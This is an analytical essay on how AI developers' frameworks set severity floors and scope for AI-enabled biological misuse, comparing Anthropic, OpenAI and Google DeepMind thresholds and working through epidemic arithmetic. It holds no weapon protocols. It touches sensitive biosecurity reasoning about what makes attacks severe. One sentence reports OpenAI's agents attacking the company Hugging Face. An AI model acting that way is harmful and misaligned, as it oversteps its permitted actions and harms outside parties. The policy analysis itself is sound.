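# How risk assessments set the scope of harm from AI-enabled biological misuse

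## What does an assessment of AI-enabled biological misuse try to find out?

Assessments of AI-enabled biological misuse are attempts to judge whether an AI system makes deliberate biological harm more likely or more severe. Such harm is disease or poisoning that someone causes with an infectious organism or a poison that living things produce. AI companies assess their own models, and government institutes and independent biosecurity researchers also write assessments.

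By July 2025 every safety framework from a leading AI developer mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude learn from text of every kind, and few have any special connection to biology, but Anthropic gives two reasons for focusing on biological risk. An attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and progress elsewhere in biotechnology may have lowered some of the material barriers to an attack. The company still considers AI-enabled biological misuse a low-probability, high-impact scenario, and says its own staff disagree about how large the risk is.

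No AI-enabled biological attack has happened, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, so assessors work from indirect evidence: answers to examination questions, written plans, supervised laboratory exercises and expert opinion. With such evidence, their findings depend a good deal on what they decided to look for.

### Risk, intent and accident

The World Health Organization (WHO) defines risk in *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) as a combination of how likely an incident is and how severe its consequences would be. A hazard is something that could cause harm, and it becomes a risk once someone has considered both likelihood and consequences. An AI model that can explain virology is therefore at most a hazard, and two assessors can agree on what it can explain but disagree about the risk.

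The simplest way to combine the two parts is to multiply them. A one-in-a-million chance of an event that kills ten million people and a one-in-a-hundred chance of an event that kills a thousand both come to ten expected deaths. WHO's definition does not require multiplication, and an assessor may well think the rarer, larger event deserves more attention even though the expected deaths are equal.

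Likelihood is harder to estimate for deliberate harm than for accidents, because deliberate harm depends on somebody choosing to act. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, Transformer notes, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare, and people who want to carry one out seldom have the skill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI could close that gap by giving expertise to people who have the motive but lack the training. The record of trained biologists shows that people with the skill seldom intend harm, but we can infer much less from it about what would happen if people who already intend harm could easily gain the skill. Model tests can't measure intent, and Anthropic says that governments know more than it does about the plans of threat actors.

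An assessment of misuse also covers only deliberate harm. WHO uses "biosafety" for measures against unintentional exposure or release, and "biosecurity" for the protection of materials, technology and information against theft, misuse and similar events. An earlier WHO (2022) glossary includes natural disease and accidental infection under "biorisk", whereas AI companies mostly use the word for deliberate misuse. Some biosecurity organisations, such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), count accidental as well as deliberate releases among the dangers of AI tools for biology. *What are biological weapons*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), warns that investigators would struggle to tell whether an outbreak came from nature, an accident, sabotage or an attack. Better disease surveillance would help in all four cases, but a misuse assessment does not estimate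 how often natural or accidental outbreaks occur.

### What makes a weapon biological

According to UNODA, a biological weapon generally consists of an agent that causes disease or poisoning and a means of delivering it. The target may be people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty, prohibits the development, production, acquisition, transfer, stockpiling and use of such weapons.

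The agent may be a pathogen or a toxin. Pathogens are organisms or viruses that cause disease. They multiply inside the body, and some spread from person to person. Toxins are poisons made by living organisms. They don't multiply, so they harm only the people who come into contact with them. Toxins are on the border between biological and chemical weapons because chemical weapons also act through the toxic properties of a substance. According to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxins fall under both that treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

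AI developers often group chemical and biological weapons together, sometimes with radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). The grouping is convenient, but it can obscure which kind of weapon the evidence is about. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), several people working on biological risk cited Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The attack is good evidence that a group with money and members may attempt mass murder, but it shows almost nothing about how a contagious disease would behave after a release.

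### Information and working capability

Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is about how much a person can do with information alone. Written protocols leave out tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as recognising by eye that a reaction has gone far enough.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that threat assessments habitually overrate written knowledge. Her main evidence is the Soviet weapons programme. An institute in Russia designed a weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan, whose staff could not make it work. Scientists from the institute had to join them, and adapting the process to local conditions took three more years of experiments. The final weapon differed from the original.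 She adds that some unwritten knowledge belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and that turning an agent into a weapon takes further stages, which need different skills and have to fit together.

These were state programmes from decades ago, and they had no assistant that could answer questions during an experiment. Anthropic emphasises this difference, arguing that a sufficiently advanced model, unlike a web page, might help when something goes wrong and so supply know-how that used to be inaccessible. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a model's instructions are still only explicit information, and that a beginner can't tell good advice from bad. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* uses the term "paradox of uplift" for this problem, in which the people who most need help are the least able to check it.

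The two sides predict different effects from better models. A better model should change little if novices fail mainly because they lack the tacit knowledge that comes from practice, but it could change a lot if they fail because the model gives them wrong answers. *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, an American research organisation, read the transcripts of novices who had used LLMs in a laboratory study and found that the models frequently gave wrong answers. This suggests that bad advice was at least part of the problem, though the lack of tacit knowledge may still have been a large barrier.

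### From a test result to a release decision

Assessments share a few terms. A threat model describes who could cause which harm, by what route, and where AI would help. Uplift is how much better a person can perform with an AI system than without it. A capability threshold describes a level of AI ability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as a filter that blocks certain answers or a check on who may use the model.

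Thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, and only loosely describe risk. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the largest developers, explains that developers use ability as a stand-in for risk because they can test it. A threshold based on risk would state an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm, but nobody can estimate either reliably.

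Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 illustrates the whole sequence. The threat model was a person with a basic scientific education who wants to obtain a weapon. In one test, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical weapons project. A control group had only the internet, while another group also had Claude, with its safeguards removed so that the test would measure the model's full ability. Biodefence experts marked the plans, and the participants with Claude scored much higher. Anthropic concluded from this and other evaluations that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would meaningfully help such a person. It then released the model with stronger protections, including software that monitors inputs and outputs and blocks a narrow class of harmful information.

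Anthropic concluded only that it could no longer show that a novice with Claude would be unable to make a weapon, and it chose caution. It calls text-based trials imperfect proxies because they leave out materials, persistence and practical skill. Frontier Model Forum recommends treating thresholds as triggers for further assessment or safeguards, since information alone may not be enough to overcome the practical obstacles. Some risk also remains after safeguards are in place. Assessors call this residual risk, and deciding to release a model means accepting it.

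### Who writes the assessments, and what follows from them

Developers publish three main kinds of document. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out thresholds and the response to each. A system card reports a particular model's test results, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a section on CBRN evaluations. A risk report contains a fuller argument about risk. The novel weapons chapter of one Anthropic risk report covers the threat model, the models' use and abilities, the company's mitigations and an overall risk assessment, followed by shorter sections on the outlook, other models and recommendations for the industry.

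Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release under voluntary agreements with AI companies. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's two purposes are to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon and to speed up medical research.

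Independent groups design tests, run experiments and study how to estimate risk from the results. SecureBio wrote a widely used virology test, and the non-profit Active Site ran the laboratory study with novices. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the research organisation GovAI, examines how to get from capability tests to estimates of risk.

A developer has an interest in the outcome of its own assessment, which is a reason for outsiders to check it, but they have only begun to do so. SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. For a later model, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* supports Anthropic's main conclusion on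 the public evidence. Its criticisms are that the conclusion relies on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

An assessment helps a developer decide whether to release a model as it stands, add safeguards, restrict some abilities to vetted users, or hold the model back. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would not release a model until it was satisfied that it had mitigated the risks (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now run vetting programmes for advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times. For a government, the useful response may lie outside AI, for example in checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

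### Five choices of scope

Every assessment settles five questions of scope, explicitly or implicitly: how severe a harm must be to count, whether the harm can spread from person to person, which attackers matter, which AI systems to review, and what to compare the AI's help with.

Severity and spread are easy to confuse. A framework that covers only mass casualties may exclude a poisoning that kills five people, no matter how likely AI makes it. Bounded harm is limited to the people directly exposed, but it can still be very large. Self-propagating harm grows after the release because infected people infect others, so its final size depends on much more than the attacker's skill.

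The kind of help that matters depends on which attacker an assessment considers. A beginner might need guidance at every step, while a trained team might gain only from help with a problem that experts can't yet solve. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who pursue known weapons, but concludes that it cannot replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need for a novel one. Both statements can be true, so whether the model counts as dangerous depends on the attacker and weapon being considered.

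AI systems vary, as attackers do. Chatbots give explanations and advice, while biological AI models, which learn from data such as DNA or protein sequences, predict structures or propose designs and usually require more expertise to use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) ranks the risk of such systems by their combined ability, accessibility and potential consequence, so the same ability can rank differently in different settings.

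The last choice is the baseline, meaning the tools that a person is assumed to have without the AI system being assessed. This choice alone can reverse a conclusion. Suppose novices write plans that experts mark out of 100. They average 20 with the internet as it was in 2023, 45 with the AI tools already on the market, and 50 with a new model. If the developer regards a gain of at least 15 points as significant, the new model's gain is significant compared with the 2023 internet (30 points) but not compared with the tools already on the market (5 points).

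The two verdicts are based on the same model, participants and marking, but different baselines. The comparison with 2023 shows how much more people can do now than they could then, including any increase that built up over several releases, each too small to matter alone. The comparison with current tools comes closer to measuring the marginal risk, which is the risk that this one model adds when the others are already available. The Frontier Model Forum sees merit in both comparisons and regards the right baseline as an open question.

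## How severe must a harm be before a framework covers it?

AI developers wrote their safety frameworks with very large harms in mind, but they define those harms differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "catastrophic" risks and relies on the plain meaning of the word, giving existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates "severe" harm from "significant but not severe" harm but gives no figure for either.

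### The biological thresholds

A framework's severity floor is the smallest harm it covers. A developer can state the floor once, in a general definition, or write it into each capability threshold. The table below gives the biology thresholds, all of which also cover chemical weapons at some level. Anthropic has one threshold for non-novel weapons (CB-1) and one for novel weapons (CB-2). OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical. Google DeepMind has a Critical Capability Level and, since April 2026, a lower Tracked Capability Level. The wording for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft dates from May 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum compared its members' frameworks.

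| Developer | Threshold | What the model would be able to do | Severity in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Stand in for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team could get from design to deployment without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | Potential for catastrophic harm, in particular consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
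| OpenAI | High | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | None in the threshold itself; the general definition of severe harm applies |
| OpenAI | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carry out, with connected equipment, the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involvement | For the expert's novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the top US danger class (CDC Class A), which OpenAI says could kill millions |
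| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Give uplift to actors with low to medium resources in reference scenarios | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked Capability Level | Give uplift to the same actors in reference scenarios | Material risk of attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm |
| Amazon | Single threshold | Give expert-level, interactive instruction, beyond what other public tools offer, that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | None |
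| Meta | Two of several scenarios | Enable small cells with low or moderate skill to succeed at complex chemical and biological workflows, or to carry out complex wet-lab protocols consistently | None |
| Microsoft | Medium | Give an expert some help with a known CBRN threat | None |
| Microsoft | High | Give an expert meaningful uplift towards a novel threat, or a medium-skilled person meaningful uplift towards a known one | None |
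| Microsoft | Critical | Give an expert meaningful uplift towards a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one | "Highly dangerous", for novel threats only |

Some of the severity wording has changed since May 2025. Google DeepMind's threshold then referred to a "mass casualty event", according to the Frontier Model Forum. The current wording, "severe scale", is more flexible but harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's earlier threshold for help to non-experts covered CBRN weapons of any size. Its current threshold, CB-1, leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and requires serious potential for catastrophic damage. Since Anthropic's policy concerns catastrophic risks, the new wording may only make explicit what the company already meant. Even so, readers of the current text could not assume that help with a small poisoning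 would cross the threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still applies to biology, though it is the oldest of the three main frameworks and OpenAI plans to revise it. In August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and a new model, Astra, showed signs of very strong hacking ability, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the framework further. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, and it announced nothing about biological severity. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI still used the existing framework on 1 September to classify Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. Later that month, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices.

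### Why a company may keep two definitions

OpenAI has a second, much lower threshold for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* documents how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The framework covers a risk if a model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, through a single incident. California's statute counts serious injuries along with deaths, so an attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would still meet its threshold. The EU's AI Act, which the Code helps developers follow, defines systemic risk by a model's reach and its foreseeable effects on things such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, and sets no casualty figure.

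Even if "thousands" means only 1,000 deaths and "hundreds of billions" only $100 billion, OpenAI's own floor is 20 times the legal one for deaths and 100 times for money.

OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from its legal compliance document. It says it wants the framework to advance the science of managing severe risks and to change with the company's practices, including where those practices exceed what the law requires. The legal document must follow the definitions legislators chose and covers only the models the laws cover, which depends partly on how much computing power went into them. Anthropic separates the two for a similar reason. It wants its policy to stay focused on its most central measures against the risks it prioritises, and says it deals with statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance documents.

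Regulators and developers have some reason to define severe harm differently. A regulator needs a fixed line to decide whether a company has complied, while a developer still learning which harms are realistic will want to revise its definitions without waiting for a legislature. But a phrase like "below the threshold for severe harm" then means little unless the reader knows which document it comes from.

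The lower floor has almost no effect on what OpenAI tests for in biology. The legal framework sorts models into three tiers, and for chemical and biological weapons the upper two repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. A model that enables a novice to create a known threat is in the middle tier whether the resulting attack would kill 60 people or 6,000. The floor has more effect on which kinds of risk the legal framework covers. OpenAI includes nuclear and radiological weapons and harmful manipulation in its legal categories. It also refers to CBRN "attacks or accidents", whereas the Preparedness Framework refers only to terror events at the High level.

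### OpenAI's five criteria

Severity is one of five criteria a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Tracking means measuring the relevant ability at each covered release and preparing safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. A risk that fails one criterion can still become a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds.

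OpenAI considers a risk plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to the severe harm. "AI might cause a pandemic" is too vague to qualify because it leaves out who would start the pandemic and where the model would help. The pathway does not have to be likely, so the criterion is fairly easy to meet.

Measurability is harder to satisfy. OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm, so a grave risk can fail this criterion because nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a Research Category without saying which criterion they fail. According to its legal framework, however, much of the knowledge is classified, and nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI says it will use Research Categories to develop threat models and better tests, which would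 partly address this problem.

OpenAI tracks chemical and biological weapons as one category. It gives priority to biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. If a model were much more capable in chemistry than in biology, those tests could miss its chemical capabilities.

A category meets the severity criterion if at least one plausible threat model reaches the minimum level of harm. Biology as a whole is therefore on the list, even though many conceivable biological attacks would be far smaller.

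A harm is "net new" only if the same actor could not already cause it, at the same scale and cost, without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of a baseline. A state laboratory that could already make a known weapon would not meet this criterion by making it with a chatbot's help, but a novice who could now make the same weapon for the first time would. A large reduction in cost could also make a harm net new.

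The last criterion requires that people feel the harm immediately, or that it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. It excludes damage that builds up slowly enough for society to correct it. A poisoning meets the criterion because its harm is immediate. An epidemic may take months to reach most of its victims, so it qualifies only if there is no workable way to stop it. Whether an epidemic qualifies therefore depends on vaccines, treatments and public health services, which are separate from the AI model.

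OpenAI's first framework had a category for dangerously persuasive models, but version 2 dropped it, saying such risks did not fit these criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agrees that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society but denies that this excuses the company. He cites OpenAI's earlier Critical threshold, which described content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. The category has partly returned as "harmful manipulation" in the legal framework, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

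### Three invented incidents

Suppose an assessor has three threat models. A single attack kills 20 people in the first, 500 in the second and 1,000,000 in the third. For simplicity, no survivors are seriously injured, and the two smaller attacks cause less than $1 billion in economic damage. The table sorts the models by severity alone and ignores the conditions about attackers and novelty.

| Deaths | OpenAI, own definition | OpenAI, legal definition | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
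|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Below the floor | Below the floor | Below the floor | No figure; "significant" at most |
| 500 | Below the floor | Covered | Probably below the floor | No figure; probably "significant" |
| 1,000,000 | Covered | Covered | Catastrophic; arguable under CB-2 | "Severe" on any ordinary reading |

The attack with 500 deaths shows most clearly how the definitions differ. Its death toll is ten times the legal threshold but below OpenAI's, which is "thousands" of deaths. Most people would call such an attack a catastrophe, and Anthropic says it uses the word in its plain meaning. But Anthropic's examples are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and an attack that killed 500 people would not normally cause either. Google DeepMind has not published the threshold that would determine whether its framework covers the attack.

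Even an event that killed a million people might not fall under CB-2 if an assessor compared only deaths. The World Health Organization has counted roughly seven million reported deaths from COVID-19, and the true number is certainly higher, so one million may not be "comparable". But Anthropic refers to consequences in general, so an assessor could also consider lost schooling, closed borders and economic damage. I expect most assessors would include such an event, though the wording does not require it.

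Small changes in the assumed casualties can change which thresholds an attack meets. If the first attack also left 60 survivors with serious injuries, California's statute would cover it, although OpenAI's summary of the statute's definition mentions only deaths. If the second left 2,000 people gravely injured, it would meet OpenAI's own threshold too. Poisons and infections can leave far more people ill than dead, so an assessor who reports only deaths may wrongly conclude that a framework doesn't cover an attack.

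Anthropic's thresholds refer to a weapon's potential rather than the harm it actually caused. CB-1 could therefore cover a weapon that killed only 20 people because the attackers made a mistake, if a competent attacker could have caused a catastrophe with it. Likewise, a death toll that was high because of bad luck does not make a weapon with little reach catastrophic. The thresholds are for judging risks in advance, and the death toll of a past attack is only one piece of evidence about those risks.

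Some frameworks also leave unclear whether to add up the harm from separate attacks. Sixty attacks with 20 deaths each would kill 1,200 people, but OpenAI's legal definition excludes all of them because it applies to each incident separately. OpenAI's own definition does not mention single incidents, and the harm it associates with the High threshold is a greater "likelihood and frequency" of terror events, which suggests that the total could matter. Google DeepMind refers to additional "expected harm", which could include the combined harm from many small attacks. However, its description of the tracked level refers to the harm that attacks could cause, so the company may have the size of each attack in mind. Careful assessors who agree on the facts could therefore disagree about whether the sixty attacks are covered.

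### What falls below the floors

A framework does not cover harms below its severity floor, but the company may still address them in other ways. OpenAI says its wider safety measures address many less severe harms, and Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on effects on society. Asking a chatbot to help poison one person breaks ordinary rules even if the framework covers only harms to thousands. However, harms below the floor are not subject to the framework's capability thresholds, testing before release, or public account of why the remaining risk is acceptable.

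OpenAI defends its high bar as a way to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. A small team can study only so many threat models, and time spent on an attack that might kill five people leaves less for one that might kill five million. Knowledge that could help someone harm a few people also overlaps heavily with ordinary medicine and toxicology. If the bar were very low, nearly every capable model would cross it, so it would not help distinguish between models, and strict filters at that level would hinder many doctors, students and safety officers.

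However, small attacks may be much more frequent than large ones. Nobody has good numbers for how AI changes that frequency, but if a model made attacks with 20 deaths far more common and large attacks only slightly more likely, a framework with a high severity floor could miss most of the added deaths. A high floor also requires assessors to predict death tolls more precisely than they can. Whether a release kills 500 people or 5,000 may depend on chance and on how quickly hospitals recognise what is happening, and assessors can't learn either from a model's test results.

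The argument for a high severity floor seems strongest for the most drastic responses. OpenAI would halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and few people would want it to do so over a scenario in which 20 people die. The argument is much weaker for measurement, because the same tests of novice uplift often apply to both small and large attacks, and recording that a model helps with small ones need not trigger a drastic response.

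Google DeepMind has moved in this direction by introducing the tracked levels, in a note added in April 2026 to its announcement of the framework's previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. At the tracked level, Google DeepMind still assesses the residual risk but does not require a safety case. This seems a sensible way to cover an attack that kills 500 people without treating it like a pandemic. It would be easier to judge if the company said roughly how many deaths it considers significant and how many it considers severe.

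The floors are poorly suited to attacks on crops and animals. A biological weapon may target either under the United Nations definition quoted earlier, but none of the thresholds in the first table mentions them. Unless people also fall ill or go hungry, such an attack can reach OpenAI's floors only through economic damage. If a hypothetical livestock disease infected no humans but destroyed $12 billion worth of animals, the loss would be twelve times the legal floor but far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's own definition. If instead $500 million worth of animals died and the other $11.5 billion came from lost exports, it would be unclear whether the losses met even the legal floor, because California's statute counts damage to property and loss of property, and a cancelled export order may be neither.

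Anthropic's framework sets no monetary threshold for harm, so an attack on a staple crop could count as "catastrophic" if it threatened something like famine or the collapse of a food system. An assessor would have to build the threat model for such an attack almost from scratch, with estimates of how far the disease spreads between farms, how much food is in storage and whether other countries can replace the lost harvest. Testing whether a novice can make a weapon that infects people doesn't provide these estimates.

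## Why does it matter whether the harm can spread by itself?

In attacks on people, the number of casualties similarly depends on both what the attacker does before the release and how the agent behaves afterward. If the harm is self-propagating, the attacker only has to start a chain of infection, rather than bring the agent to every victim as bounded harm requires.

According to Montague (2023), an agent that can't spread has large effects only when a delivery system applies it widely, as with a chemical or nuclear weapon. The biological agents that raise fears of global effects need no special delivery mechanism, because they replicate and travel far beyond the place of release. The letters that carried a biological agent through the US post in 2001 caused bounded harm. They killed five people and, as Transformer notes, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history.

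### The arithmetic of spread

The deaths from a bounded attack are the product of three quantities:

deaths = people exposed × chance of infection × fatality rate

Suppose an attack exposes 10,000 people, 20% of them become infected, and 10% of the infected die. That makes 2,000 infections and 200 deaths. If the attacker exposes twice as many people, the deaths double to 400. An attack that exposes 10,000 people also can't kill more than 10,000.

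Now suppose that infected people can infect others. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each of them infects. At R = 0.9, the first 2,000 people infect 1,800 others, who infect 1,620 more, and so on until the outbreak dies out. Each original case leads to an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1−R) cases, counting itself. At R = 0.9 that is 10, so the attack causes 20,000 infections and 2,000 deaths. The harm is still roughly proportional to the size of the release, but an assessor who counted only the people directly exposed would underestimate it by a factor of ten. That error could change the verdict, because 2,000 deaths would reach OpenAI's floor of "thousands" and 200 would not.

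When R is above 1, each round of infection is larger than the one before until the disease starts to run out of people to infect. The final-size equation gives the share of the population, z, that has caught the disease by the end. Each infected person has potentially infectious contact with R others on average. If those contacts fall at random across the population, the average person receives Rz of them. The chance of receiving none at all is then exp(−Rz), by the standard formula for random events of this kind (the Poisson distribution). The people who receive none are the ones who escape infection, and they make up a share 1 − z of the population. So

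z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

The equation has no simple formula for z, but trial and error gives a value quickly. At R = 2, putting z = 0.8 into the right-hand side gives 1 − exp(−1.6), which is about 0.8 again, so roughly 80% of the population becomes infected.

The table applies these formulas to the same attack, with 2,000 initial infections and a 10% fatality rate, in a population of ten million with no immunity.

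| R | Total infections | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 1.1 | about 1.8 million | about 180,000 |
| 2 | about 8 million | about 800,000 |
| 3 | about 9.4 million | about 940,000 |

Most of the difference in deaths occurs when R is close to 1. Deaths rise about ninetyfold as R goes from 0.9 to 1.1, but by less than a fifth as it goes from 2 to 3. An assessor therefore needs to know fairly precisely whether an agent's R is above or below 1, but a rough estimate of how far above 1 it is will do.

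Whether the harm can spread also changes which kind of help matters. For a weapon that doesn't spread, help that lets an attacker reach twice as many people doubles the deaths. For a weapon with an R of 2, the same help hardly affects the final toll, and the main question is whether AI makes the attack more likely to happen at all.

The final-size equation assumes that everybody is equally susceptible, that people mix at random and that nobody does anything about the outbreak. If 40% of the population were already immune, R would start at 1.2 instead of 2, and about 19% of the population would become infected instead of 80%. In practice, people also avoid each other when they are frightened, and health services isolate cases and trace contacts. R is also only an average. If most infected people infect nobody and a few infect dozens, many outbreaks will die out by chance even though R is above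 1.

Some of the omissions make the estimate too low. The 10% fatality rate might rise once hospitals are full, and the formula leaves out deaths caused by disruption to other medical care or the food supply. The figure of 800,000 deaths therefore illustrates what happens without intervention and is not a forecast.

### Why rare events can dominate the expected harm

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance of a bounded attack that kills 100 people and a 0.01% chance of a self-propagating attack that kills 1,000,000. The expected death toll is 1 from the bounded attack and 100 from the self-propagating one. The self-propagating attack accounts for about 99% of the expected deaths, even though it is a hundred times less likely.

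If an AI model doubled the chance of the bounded attack, it would add one expected death. Raising the chance of the larger attack from 0.01% to 0.0101% would add just as many, but no test of a model could detect such a small change. The comparison also depends heavily on the true chance of the larger attack, which nobody knows. If it were one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the two attacks would account for the same number of expected deaths.

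*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) makes a similar argument with historical data. It uses earlier estimates that biological and chemical terrorist attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. Attacks that kill 1,000 people would then be about 30 times rarer than attacks that kill one, but each would kill 1,000 times as many. If the pattern holds for even larger attacks, most of the expected deaths come from the rarest and largest events. Conventional terrorism follows the pattern too, even though its attacks aren't contagious. Most deaths from terrorism in the United States happened on 11 September 2001.

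The extrapolation's weak point is its assumption that the pattern continues. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a record of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Many were hoaxes or threats, and only one killed anybody. These incidents are probably poor evidence of how often someone would release an agent that spreads widely, which requires a different weapon and perhaps a different kind of attacker. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the extrapolation naive and offer it only as a rough guide to orders of magnitude.

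Their evidence on warfare bears more directly on spread. Records of Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns give a mean of 330 casualties per attack, but one attack led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, about as many as 90 average attacks would have harmed. The figures are uncertain and the attacks predate modern medicine, but they show that spread can make one attack in a series cause more harm than all the others combined.

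### Where the frameworks draw the line

The main company frameworks don't separate threats that spread from those that don't. OpenAI's comes closest, because its Critical threshold refers to the top US danger class, whose features it lists as "high mortality, ease of transmission". A novel agent of that severity could kill millions, and OpenAI expects society to have few safeguards against it.

The Critical threshold doesn't clearly separate threats that spread between people from those that don't. The official US class also includes agents that hardly pass between people, so belonging to it doesn't mean an agent is contagious. A model can also reach the threshold by producing a regulated threat from start to finish without human involvement, and that threat could be a well-known one that doesn't spread.

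Anthropic doesn't mention transmission in either of its thresholds, but the standard it sets for harm in CB-2, the novel-weapons threshold, is a pandemic. According to *For the Good of the Globe*, COVID-19 caused around 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about twice the reported total for the whole pandemic. At the infection and fatality rates in the example above, a bounded attack would have to expose 750 million people to kill that many. So in practice, CB-2 seems to be mostly about agents that spread. Anthropic's wording could still cover agents that don't, because it compares consequences in general and includes dissemination, where relevant, among the tasks the model would help with.

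Both companies do distinguish known threats, at High and CB-1, from mostly novel ones, at Critical and CB-2. Whether a threat is novel is a separate question from whether its harm spreads, as the next table shows. The table omits the conditions about who the attacker is.

| | Bounded | Self-propagating |
|---|---|---|
| Known | High; CB-1 if the weapon has serious potential for catastrophic damage; Critical if a model can make a regulated agent without human involvement | The same thresholds, even if the weapon could kill millions |
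| Novel | Critical if the threat is "highly dangerous"; CB-2 only if the consequences could rival those of COVID-19 | Critical and CB-2, if the threat is severe enough |

A known agent that spreads could kill far more people than a novel poison. Yet under OpenAI's thresholds, the company could have to halt development if a model helps an expert create the poison, but would only need strong safeguards if it helps a novice make the contagious agent. If the thresholds were meant to rank threats by the number of people they could kill, the contagious agent would trigger the stricter response.

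There is still a reasonable case for using novelty, because it roughly indicates how poorly prepared a society would be. OpenAI says that High capabilities increase existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ones open a new route with no ready precedent. Doctors may already have a test, a vaccine or a treatment for a known disease, and part of the population may be immune. None of this is likely for a disease nobody has seen before. But a known disease can spread widely if few people are immune and vaccine stocks are small. When a developer reports that a model has crossed High or CB-1, readers can't tell whether the threat it has in mind would spread beyond the people directly exposed, though the developer could state this in a sentence.

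### Global catastrophic biological risk

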